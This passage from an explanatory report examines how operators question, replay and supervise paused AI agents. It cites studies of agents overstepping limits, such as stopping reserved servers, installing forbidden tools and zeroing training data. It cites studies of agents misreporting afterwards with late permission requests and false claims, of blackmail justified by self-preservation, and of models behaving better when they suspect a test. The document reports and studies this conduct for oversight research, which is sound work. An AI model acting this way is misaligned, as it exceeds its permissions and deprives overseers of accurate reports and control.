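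The questions in all of these experiments were about a planted word, which is much simpler than the reason for an action. The evidence on reasons is less encouraging. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues with lists of scientists, the models usually gave a different reason even though they had access to the true one, written in plain words in their scratchpads.

### Admitting a known violation

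An operator may care more about whether the agent has acted without permission than about its reasons. In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) built pairs of simulated office tasks that differed in a single fact, such as whether a policy allowed an action. They then looked at runs in which an agent had read that the action was not allowed, took it anyway and reported to the user.

Such violations occurred in 2% to 13% of runs, depending on the model. After a violation, 5% of reports from Gemma-4 were false, as were 7% from gpt-oss, 46% from Qwen3.8 and 71% from Muse, all open-weight models. A language model checked the reports against the log. A small blind audit found that it had accepted some false reports as candid, so the true rates of false reporting may be higher.

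In one run, Muse had to reduce a company's cloud bill. It read that another team had reserved a group of servers and that nobody was allowed to stop them. Muse stopped them, saw that the command had succeeded, and wrote in its scratchpad that this violated policy. Then it asked for permission to stop the servers, as if it had not yet done so. When the request was denied, it reported that it had not stopped them.

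Fayyazi and colleagues found that, across 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports that followed a late permission request were false, compared with 8% of the others. Differences between models account for part of the gap. Muse gave false reports about 70% of the time with or without a late request. Gemma-4 and gpt-oss rarely made late requests, but their false reports were 11 to 23 times as common after one as otherwise.

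An operator who pauses at a permission request should check whether the command has already run. An approval prompt from the harness appears before the command takes effect, but the agent can write its own request at any time, even after the command has run.

Showing the agent the evidence may not help much. When the researchers inserted the true activity log before the report, the rate of false reports after late requests fell only from 80% to 71%. A structured reporting prompt, called an evidence contract, reduced the rate of false reports by 49 percentage points on Muse but raised it by 25 points on gpt-oss.

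Direct questions sometimes produce an admission. Fayyazi and colleagues cite a simulated case from *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) in which a model secretly replaced some of a training run's data with zeros and reported "no operational errors". It disclosed the change only when someone asked about it directly. An operator who had read only the report would have seen no sign of a problem to ask about.

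Asking a model how candid it usually is would be a poor substitute. *AgentHabit* (2026) gave 14 models multiple-choice questions about their own habits and compared the answers with their behaviour on everyday tasks. In 96.4% of answers, the models said they typically admit an error explicitly when they correct it, but they did so in 22.9% of the observed cases. Explicit admission was the most common behaviour for only one model.

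Some mistakes made the models look worse than they were. In 60.7% of answers, the models said that they make no visible check after receiving feedback, but this was true in only 36.6% of cases. The models may simply be bad at describing their habits, sometimes too favorably and sometimes too unfavorably.

### Questions the engineer can check

*Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (Cuadros and Maiga, 2026) describes a real case from a university laboratory, in which an agent had acknowledged an instruction not to install a certain tool. Hours later, a researcher wrote "continué", meaning "keep talking", and the agent treated it as approval to install the tool. About twelve minutes after the conversation began, the researcher noticed and interrupted the agent with a good question: "Wait, what are you installing?" The researcher then wrote "Stop".

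The agent stopped and explained that it had misinterpreted the message as authorisation. Later, without being asked, it told a second agent that the process had failed because a necessary component was missing. In a structured debrief, it gave a third account, describing a policy violation. The explanation changed with the circumstances, and no one could tell from the records which version, if any, gave the actual cause of the installation.

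The shell log and the disk held a definite answer to the question "What are you installing?" The agent had added 107 unauthorised components and overwritten a registry of its existing skills. The second agent missed both in a routine review, and they were found only in a fuller examination days later. The operator would have needed to check the files as well as question the agent.

In the disk-space example, the engineer could ask questions of either type:

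| Question to the agent | How the engineer can check the answer |
|---|---|
| Which folder will the command delete? | Read the pending command |
| Who gave permission to delete it? | Search the user's messages |
| Which command showed that it holds backups? | Search the tool log for that command and its output |
| Is any program using the files? | List the open files on the server |
| Why did you choose this folder? | Compare with the scratchpad, which may leave out the reason |
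| Would you have deleted it without asking if nobody had been watching? | Nothing in this session can settle it |

A question with a checkable answer can help the engineer even if the answer is false. If the agent replies that it inferred the contents from the folder's name, the engineer knows which check is missing. If it says that it listed the open files and found none, but the log contains no such command, the engineer has caught a false claim and has good reason to stop the run. An answer such as "I am confident that these are old backups" gives the engineer nothing to check.

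Agents are also reasonably good sources for facts about their own work. In the software-repair experiment by Xu and colleagues, a copy of the agent answered questions about the state of the task far better than a reader of the agent's reports could. Questions about permission may be easier than questions about motive. Hao and colleagues took an instruction to omit an item out of the scratchpad and put it in the user's prompt, and the model then said it had omitted the item because the user asked it to. This was a small case study, but an operator can confirm such an answer by finding the instruction.

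A specific answer can still be false. Fayyazi and colleagues examined published customer-service simulations with four older models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The agents made 227 changes that broke the rules, and before 26% of these they told the customer something untrue that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. They never did this before the 667 permitted changes. An operator who asked why a change was allowed might have received the same false claim, but could have checked when the booking was made.

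A false answer about motive is harder to recover from. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) similarly argues that an auditing method that confidently names the wrong behaviour is worse than one that produces no answer, because it can send the auditor after the wrong problem. If the agent forgot an instruction to leave all of `/data` alone, but the engineer accepts "I misread the folder's name" and corrects only that, the agent could delete something else there.

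### What a question does to the rest of the run

The engineer's question and the agent's answer both stay in the context and affect what the model writes afterwards. "Did you check whether anything is using this folder?" is also a reminder to check. The agent may inspect the next five folders before deleting anything only because the recent text is about checking.

Shan, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Interactive Monitoring* that agents with a hidden, assigned goal achieved it less often when an automated monitor questioned them about their actions than when they only expected oversight. A person's question enters the agent's context in the same way, so it probably has some of this effect. But a single interruption is unlikely to have the same effect as a monitor that can ask at every step, and questions can't undo actions the agent has already completed.

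An improvement in the agent's behavior after questioning is welcome, but it makes the agent's later conduct harder to interpret. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be careful, checking 95% of folders before deleting them, or careless, checking only 20%. If it checks five folders out of five in an uninterrupted run, the probability that it is careful rises from 50% to more than 99.9%, treating the checks as independent. But if the engineer's question raises the careless agent's rate to 80% for the rest of the run, five checks out of five after the question would raise that probability only to about 70%.

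Signs of observation or testing may have a similar effect. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) reports that, in simulations, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. This doesn't prove that the belief caused the difference, because the two sets of runs may have differed in other ways.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing so. In Anthropic's tests of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, descriptions of its activations showed signs of this in 16% of cases. A model may not act on such a suspicion, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

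Other evidence suggests that observation makes little difference to some models. *From 8B to Frontier* tested 22 models in simulated scenarios involving blackmail, espionage and murder. The instructions ranged from telling the model it was being monitored to telling it that no human would review its actions. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic misbehaved in 0% to 1% of runs under every instruction. DeepSeek V3.2 misbehaved in 94% to 100% of runs, depending on the scenario, and safety instructions helped only a little.

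The low rates are reassuring about those scenarios, but they can't show how the five models behave when they believe nobody is watching. A model told in the prompt that it is unobserved may not believe it, particularly if the scenario looks like a test. Dramatic scenarios may also be a poor guide to ordinary carelessness, such as deleting a folder without looking inside.

Unlike a test, a pause suggests to the agent that the work is real and that a person is reading. These experiments did not measure how much difference that makes over a long run. An engineer who wants to know how the agent behaves without supervision should give more weight to the log from before the pause and to sessions that nobody interrupted. To get an answer without influencing the run, the engineer can put the question to a copy of the session and let the original continue without it.

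## Checkpoints: experiments that restart an agent from the moment of the pause

Besides answering questions, a copy of a paused session can continue the task while the original waits, so the engineer can see whether it asks to delete the folder again. Running an agent from a saved state like this is called a replay. Several replays give some idea of how often the agent would do the same thing from the same point, which a transcript of a single run can't show.

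### What a checkpoint has to hold

The model's state is easy to save because its activations can be recomputed from the text. A checkpoint needs the exact messages and the harness's variables, such as pending tool calls and the list of commands the user has already allowed. The agent's environment is harder to save. It may include files, running programs, a database, and a browser with open pages and active logins.

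Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 agent systems and found that their checkpoints cover very different parts of this. Four of the systems show the range:

| System | What a checkpoint saves | What the engineer could recover after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Messages, intermediate results and pending steps | The conversation, but not the folder |
| Hermes | Project files, before edits and before commands it recognises as destructive | Files of up to 10 MB inside the project |
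| Cline | All workspace files and the task history | The folder, if it was inside the workspace |
| E2B | The disk and memory of a sandbox, including running programs | Everything inside the sandbox |

A live database is usually far larger than 10 MB, so Hermes would probably lose the one file that mattered.

Some systems save a sandbox's files but not its memory, and rebuild the sandbox from the files. According to *TenonAgent* (2026), this is safe only if the last action and everything it started have finished, all lasting changes are in designated folders, and later actions do not depend on a background program, an open connection or an interactive shell session. If a task does not meet these conditions, TenonAgent keeps the sandbox running. The engineer's server would not meet them if the database was running on it.

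Saving more than an agent's files doesn't have to take long. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports that an E2B snapshot took about 1.1 seconds. A simpler method that copied only the files took 14.2 seconds to restore a session, about half of it spent repeating the agent's earlier actions. Both delays are short compared with the time a person needs to read a transcript.

Restoring a checkpoint does not undo the agent's effects on the outside world. Wu and colleagues give the example of an agent that requests a new cloud credential and fails before recording it. After a rollback, the agent requests another one, and the first stays active but untracked. Replays can multiply these effects, so twenty replays of an agent that emails customers could send twenty emails. To prevent repeated deletions by the disk-space agent, the harness can record each deletion request without running it, or the engineer can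 run the replays on a copy of the disk.

### Checking that the restored run matches

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) tested how closely replays reproduce old runs. They took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and reran the recorded code in a fresh copy of the environment. They did not call a model, so the agent's choices could not vary.

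With the environment's declared settings, 42 of the 71 replays matched the original in printed output, database changes and test results. Most of the 29 mismatches were harmless. Twenty-five first differed in the text of a login token's expiry time, and 24 of those reached the same database and test results when Liu and Lu let them finish. In the other four, the stored data differed, although the printed output and test results were the same. When Liu and Lu also reset the random number generator before every step, 68 of the 71 replays matched.

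Two restored sessions could pass every check and still behave differently afterwards. In one case, one copy had received 20 different login tokens, while the other had received the same token 20 times. The checks missed this because the program had printed only the first token. When Liu and Lu logged out with the current token, the copy with a single token lost its access and could no longer write to a playlist, but the copy with 20 different tokens still could.

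An operator can't inspect every hidden variable, but can replay the session unchanged and check whether the agent behaves as it did originally. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes this control as part of a reporting standard. Under the standard, anyone who claims that part of an agent's history caused its failure should restart the agent from a frozen state with that part removed or replaced, and repeat the test unless the replay is exact. According to the paper, exact replay may be unavailable for hosted models.

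### Why the same input can give different output

A live model restarted from a perfect checkpoint can still act differently each time, because most products choose each token partly at random. If deleting a folder and checking it first are both likely next steps, some replays will delete it and others will check it first.

Always taking the most probable token removes the randomness of sampling, but restarted runs can still differ. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. On a busy server, the number of requests processed together can change that order. The difference is tiny, but it can change which of two almost tied tokens the model picks, and all the later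 text builds on that token.

In an agent, small differences grow quickly because each action changes what the model reads next. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from its list of options and ran the agent again. One step later, the original and edited runs chose the same action in only 28% of pairs, and the word overlap between the pages they had reached was 0.52, where 1 means identical. Comparing two replays line by line is therefore less useful than running many and counting how often each outcome occurs.

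### Replaying the disk-space decision

When the approval prompt appears, the transcript already contains the deletion request. The engineer has to cut the request before replaying, or the replay would start with the decision made. Replays that keep the sentence about old backups show what the agent does after reaching that conclusion. To measure how often the agent reaches it, the engineer has to cut back further, to the folder listing.

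Suppose the engineer cuts back to the listing and runs 20 replays, each continuing until the agent asks to delete the folder or finishes without asking. If the agent asks in 14 of them, the estimated rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 46% to 88%. The engineer chose this moment because of what the agent did in the paused run, so that run shouldn't be counted.

If none of the 20 asks to delete the folder, the true rate could still be well above zero. The formula used earlier for a probe's false alarm rate, solved for the rate p with 20 cases, gives the 95% upper bound:

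p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The agent might therefore still delete the folder in up to 14% of runs. Bringing the bound down to 1% would take 299 replays.

The engineer can then change one fact. Suppose the listing showed that nobody had modified the folder since 2024. The engineer changes the date to this morning and runs another 20 replays. If deletions fall from 18 in 20 to 5 in 20, the date clearly affects the choice. A fall from 18 to 12 could still be chance (p ≈ 0.06 in Fisher's exact test), so 20 replays per version can detect only large effects. If the agent's earlier text mentions "files from 2024", the engineer has to change that too, or the model's input will contain a contradiction.

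These counts measure the model's tendency at that point, not what caused the agent to act as it did in the run the engineer paused. If the true deletion rates were 90% with the old date and 25% with the new one, then of every 90 deletions with the old date, at least 65 would depend on that date and up to 25 might happen with either. Replays can't show which group the paused run belongs to.

Like the other records, the counts from the 20 replays don't show whether the folder is a backup, because the agent reads the same folder name each time. A replay may show this if the agent can run harmless commands on the real server, because it could list the open files and find the database.

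Replays are more useful for choosing a remedy. If the agent almost never repeats the request, restarting from the listing will probably produce a better run. If it repeats the request 18 times in 20, restarting is unlikely to help, and the engineer needs to add a correction.

### Restarting partway through the reasoning

The same method can test individual sentences in the scratchpad. *Thought Anchors* (2025) measured a sentence's importance by cutting the reasoning off just before it, generating new continuations and comparing the final answers. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) extended this to a simulated case of blackmail, in which a model working as a company's email assistant learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model.

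Some of the models' reasoning mentioned self-preservation, in sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Macar and colleagues tested whether such sentences gave the real motive for the blackmail. They took 20 blackmail runs from each of four open-weight models and generated 100 new continuations for every sentence. A model often writes a removed idea again a few sentences later, so they kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted how many attempts that took.

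Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, needing about one to four attempts. Removing them also barely changed the outcome. The measure was KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities and is zero when they are identical:

D = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the probability of each outcome without the idea and q is its probability with the original sentence. For self-preservation sentences, D was about 0.001 to 0.003. In a simpler case with only two outcomes, a fall in blackmail from 90% to 88% would give about 0.002, whereas a fall from 90% to 50% would give 0.51. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing the executive about the affair, had larger effects.

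So an alarming sentence may have little effect on what an agent does, and an operator who corrects only the stated motive may not change the plan. Macar and colleagues don't claim that self-preservation played no part inside the models, since their method tests only the text. The result also comes from a single scenario.

They found that the way a researcher edits the reasoning matters too. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had little effect on its rate. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself produced in that context had much larger effects, eliminating blackmail in some cases. The handwritten ones often fitted the surrounding text badly, and the model ignored them or soon wrote over them. If the engineer types "this may be a live database" into the scratchpad and the agent deletes the folder anyway, that doesn't prove that a doubt of its own would have made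 no difference. (Hao and colleagues did get large effects from inserted sentences, but theirs included an explicit instruction to leave an item out.)

Sometimes an influence is spread across many sentences of a model's reasoning. Macar and colleagues took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a hint but that never mentioned the hint. They put the first few sentences into a prompt without the hint, let the model finish 100 times, and repeated this with more and more of the text. Across 40 questions, the share of answers that matched the hint mostly rose gradually as they included more text. The hint had slightly changed many small choices, including how often the model stopped to reconsider. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often across all the hinted reasoning. A folder's name could influence an agent in the same way, and the engineer would then be unable to trace the influence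 to a single sentence.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it requires. At 100 continuations per sentence, 50 sentences of reasoning would need 5,000 continuations. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to analysis after the fact than to live monitoring.

### Replacing an action

Replays can also test a proposed correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses them to find the step that caused a failure. The researcher changes one step, reruns the rest and sees whether the outcome changes.

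A better result after a change may still be luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that rerunning a whole task mixes up repairing a failure with getting a different run by chance. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by adding a placebo. They restore the agent to the moment before a chosen step, replace its action and let it continue five times. Then they do the same with the original action:

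causal repair = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

In one failed run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven models proposed a better email, and with each one the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one in five after the original email, so each repair scored 80 points. Another model instead changed a refund from one step earlier. The agent succeeded in three of five continuations with the original refund and in none with the changed one, so this change scored −60.

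As a placebo, Canale and Soulis picked steps at random and changed nothing, and the agents still succeeded in 27.7% of continuations. Without this comparison, a useless correction would have appeared to fix more than a quarter of the failures. Of the 13 models that diagnosed 62 failed runs, the best scored 51.3 points, and no two models differed by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple comparisons.

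A second test put five models in a position similar to that of an operator at an approval prompt. Each model watched 87 recorded runs, 62 of which were going to fail. Before every irreversible action, the model could let the action proceed or replace it, with one replacement allowed per run. The models intervened in 59 to 62 of the failing runs and in only 1 to 8 of the 25 that were going to succeed. But their interventions raised the success rate on the failing runs by only 31 to 46 percentage points. The models were much better at recognising that a run needed help than at giving it the right help at the right moment.

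GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards but 30.6 when it watched the same runs live. In 81% of its live interventions on failing runs, it made the agent look something up instead of correcting the pending action, and it tended to do so early. The agent could then read the document and still make the same mistake later. An engineer who replaces the deletion with "look inside the folder first" takes a similar risk, and should watch what the agent does with the answer. These results come from a simulated online shop with failures that the agents tended to repeat, so the numbers may not apply to rarer mistakes.

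### When stepping in helps

A warning that a run will probably fail doesn't show whether the operator can prevent the failure. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two agents with the same estimated risk of failure, 0.82. An expert could rescue the first, but the second has reached a state from which nobody can finish the task. The operator should hand the first task to the expert and end the second run.

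Zhang and colleagues measured this with replays in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. They rebuilt a point in the middle of a run and tried every available action from it, which here meant continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Each result received a score, or utility, that rewarded success and subtracted the costs of steps and handovers. The advantage of intervening at a state h is

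τ(h) = Q_intervene(h) − Q_continue(h)

where Q is the expected utility of each choice. The probability of failure affects only Q_continue. (The formula earlier for the value of a pause assumed that stopping prevents all of the harm, which removes this problem by assumption.)

Among states with an estimated failure risk above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of state were mixed together along the risk scale, so no threshold could separate them. In one test, recalibrating the scores to make them more accurate as probabilities cut the average calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but left the quality of the decisions unchanged.

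The researchers then changed the monitor's training target from failure to the utility of handing over, and kept its inputs, learning method and way of choosing thresholds the same. Regret, the average utility lost compared with the best action at each point, fell from 0.51 to 0.09.

That experiment used a perfect expert. In a live test on 300 new tasks, GPT-5.4 took over instead, and a monitor trained on the results of replays competed with one that acted on the risk of failure:

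| Policy | Tasks handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over when failure looks likely | 48% | 37% |
| Monitor trained on replayed outcomes | 35% | 45% |
| Always hand over | 100% | 40% |

The agents were small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The gains were much smaller on two sets of reasoning questions, where intervening only meant asking the same model to check its answer. Regret fell by at most 0.03 on those questions. The live test also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from better handovers and how much from knowing when to quit.

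Still, the result suggests that an operator at a pause should ask which available action would improve the outcome, as well as how likely things are to go wrong. If the folder is intact, the engineer can protect the data by denying the deletion. If the agent has already deleted the database, the better choice at the same estimated risk may be to end the run and look for a copy elsewhere.

### Tools for rewinding and editing a run

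Some tools let an operator make these changes by hand. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and run the agents again from there. A diagram shows how the new session differs from the old one.

The AGDebugger user study had two parts. Six people first examined two failed runs each, one with AGDebugger and one with a version that couldn't reset messages and lacked the diagram. Eight other people then received a list of errors drawn from those findings and had 30 minutes to try to steer the agents to the right answer. At a real pause, the operator would have no such list and would have to find the mistake before editing anything, without knowing whether there was one. Fourteen participants are also too few to estimate how often such edits work.

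Rewinding only part of a session can create new errors. Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that repairs a security flaw, runs the tests and records that they passed. If a rollback then restores the old files but keeps the later conversation, the agent may submit the faulty version because its history still contains the repaired version's test result. If the engineer restored only the conversation, the agent would have a folder listing from before the deletion and no record that the folder is gone.

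Rewinding an agent without editing anything can fix a failure only by chance. In the *Repair or Resample?* experiments, cited by Canale and Soulis, rerunning failed tasks without guidance repaired only 6.9% of them.

### Resuming after the world has changed

Most pauses end with the same session continuing, often with a new message from the operator. *When Users Change Their Mind* tested web agents in this situation by replaying each run to 60% of its original length and inserting a message that added, corrected or withdrew a requirement. The share of successful runs rose quickly over the next ten or so actions and then levelled off. With added requirements, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about 50% after ten actions and 55% after thirty. If a correction has had no visible effect after ten actions, it may never have one. (The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.)

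In one example, an agent was comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the old address stayed in the "From" field and the agent reported times for the wrong route. The conclusion that agents "often" keep stale assumptions goes beyond this evidence, because the study did not count how many failures had that cause.

Interruptions may also do harm. Of the tasks that an agent completed without the extra requirement, it failed between 1 in 22 (Opus 4.5) and 5 in 14 (Mistral Large 3) when it received the requirement. The experiment had no placebo, so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs.

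The operator may not know that anything has changed. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested agents by altering a record after they had read it, without telling them. The experiment did not pause the agents, but a record can also change while an operator spends ten minutes reading during a pause, which leaves the resumed agent in the same position. In one task, the location of a clinic appointment changed before the agent confirmed the booking, and in another, the limit on an insurance policy changed before the agent approved a claim. The table gives the number of successful runs, grouped by what the agent saw just before its final action.

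| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder and link | Current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic booking, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance claim, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

Without extra information, Opus 5 failed every clinic booking but looked up the insurance policy again in all ten runs. The wording of the tasks may explain the difference, since only the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at approval. The clinic result is the strongest statistically. Sonnet's improvement was significant on its own but not after correction for all twelve tests in the paper, and Gemini's was not significant.

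The reminder is the condition most relevant to an operator because it resembles what people tend to type when they resume an agent. It included an instruction to verify the appointment and a link to the right page, but Opus 5 followed the link in only 1 of 16 runs. "Check that nothing has changed" may be just as ineffective with the disk-space agent, so before resuming it, the engineer should list the folder and its open files again and paste the output into the message.

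## What operators notice: experiments with people

An up-to-date list of open files protects the engineer's database only if somebody notices the database on it. Researchers have tested people on this sort of task much less than they have tested models, and mostly in small groups. The results vary widely, partly because the experiments use quite different tasks.

### Older research on watching machines

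Psychologists studied the problem long before AI agents existed. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps, and to report the rare times it jumped twice as far. Each session lasted two hours, but people missed more of the jumps after just the first half hour.

Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating a job can leave the operator with a harder one. The operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, but no longer gets the practice that taking over requires. Endsley and Kiris tested part of this in 1995 with people who made navigation decisions with a computer's help. When the computer failed, people who had been relying on full automation took longer to decide for themselves and had understood the situation less well. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey found that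 complacency, meaning checking a reliable machine too little, appears mainly when other work competes for people's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and practice alone doesn't remove it.

The engineer with the nearly full server has other work to do, and the agent is usually reliable and has issued a long run of harmless commands. This research suggests that the engineer is quite likely to approve the deletion without noticing anything wrong.

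### One dangerous command among routine ones

The largest test of that prediction comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Through a research vendor, the company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

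The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often one side caught a command that the other missed, and the rest of this table follows from the totals:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The bottom row shows that the testers were a poor backstop for the classifier. They refused only 6 of the 116 commands it let through, or 5%, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. Using both checks together would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Presumably some of the commands looked less alarming than others to both people and the classifier.

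Testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This looks like the decline that Mackworth found. (Some of it may have another cause, since the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved things fastest from the start.)

In the disk-space example, assuming no false alarms, the formula for the value of a pause gives about 0.08 at a detection rate of 17%, 0.02 at 5% and 0.44 at 89%. But at a 5% detection rate, an engineer who also refused 2.5% of the harmless commands would lose the whole benefit. Anthropic gives no false alarm rate for either the testers or the classifier in this experiment, and a check that blocked every command would have had a 100% detection rate.

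There are other reasons for caution. Anthropic ran the study on its own product and used the result to justify changing the product's default setting. The testers were working on code that wasn't theirs and had nothing to lose if the agent destroyed it. If a tester read a destructive command, reasoned that it couldn't hurt anyone in a test environment and approved it to get on with the job, that counted as a miss. An engineer whose own database is at risk has a much better reason to read carefully and say no.

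The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which would tend to make them more careful, and Anthropic chose commands that were meant to be obvious. The 13.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the engineer would catch the deletion. But the lack of stakes would need to have a large effect to account for the whole gap between the testers and the classifier.

### When more of the actions are wrong

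A smaller experiment gives a much better picture of human approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of everyday tasks. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, a second relied on a model to review them, and a third wrote standing rules in advance.

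Based on the counts in the paper, the first group blocked about 60% of the unrequested actions, the automated review about 54%, and the group with standing rules about 40%. The people in the first group did slightly better than the automated review, but a six-percentage-point gap in a study this size could easily be due to chance.

A likely reason the result differs from Anthropic's is that the participants saw a bad action every two or three prompts, while Anthropic's testers saw one in a whole session. The participants had also just practised on two examples from each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information. They therefore had good reason to expect bad actions and a fair idea of what those would look like.

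The standing rules did worst. For each category of action, participants could tell the system to allow it, never allow it or ask each time. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so most decisions waited until the action came up. The average number of prompts fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but when prompted, participants approved most of what they should have refused. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand. Yan compared the three designs as wholes, so the experiment can't show why this group approved more.

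### Defects that pass the tests

A permission prompt shows the operator the command in question, but sometimes nothing on the screen is obviously wrong and the operator has to work out what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it failed the supplied checks, and a comment named the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. They told participants in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

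Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome, or 39%. They missed the other 43, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it, so confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed it.

In one task, the agent had to write a function that kept a running total of a member's charges, and the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, and neither would a test with a cancelled charge. A charge followed by an equal refund would expose it at once, because the total should be zero. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got towards a test like that:

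| Stage reached | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| Started the task | 71 |
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Tested something that the requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(The other two fixes came about without a targeted test.)

People nearly always did something extra. The biggest drop came when they chose what to do, because in 23 tasks they made only a general check, such as rerunning the same example or asking the agent to review its own code. In five others they had the evidence on the screen but didn't understand it. For the disk-space engineer, a general check would be to reread the list of folder sizes or ask the agent whether it is sure. The equivalent of the refund test would be to list the programs that have files open in the folder.

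Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference to the share fixed.

The experiment also tested whether a visible failure makes people more alert. When a silent defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11 (9%). People may stop being suspicious after a single success, which would be worrying for anyone supervising an agent that is usually right.

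But the second figure comes from only six people, and it's oddly low. Participants who hadn't yet seen a visible failure in that round caught 39% of the silent defects. If a visible failure made people careful only briefly, detection should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Some of the drop is probably due to chance, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

The researchers also looked for outward signs that someone was checking properly. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. People who caught the defect also spent a larger share of their time not typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

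Eye tracking didn't reliably show whether someone had caught or missed a silent defect. Some differences appeared when the researchers pooled everyone's data, but they disappeared or reversed in the 16 people who had caught one defect and missed the other. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch didn't distinguish catches from misses either. Those 16 people tended to rate themselves as more thorough on the task where they caught the defect, by 0.93 points out of 5. An operator deciding whether to trust a check might therefore do better to ask whether they were as thorough as usual than whether they feel confident.

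### Following the agent's path

Web agents raise a related problem, because the person checking usually sees the task the way the agent went through it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The most common mistake was the agent estimating the youth price when it couldn't find it. This happened to six people. Three of them noticed, but none of those three got the right answer.

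The second study compared three ways of summarising a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with citations, and a "specification" that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants said so in 39% of cases with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each type of summary came with different tasks, so the ranking is tentative.

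However, people's written explanations of their mistakes fit the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process had looked reasonable. A flowchart makes the process easy to see, but a sensible plan looks the same whether or not the agent carried out each step properly. For example, "Find the largest folder, identify it as old backups, delete it" looks sensible even if the agent has misidentified the folder.

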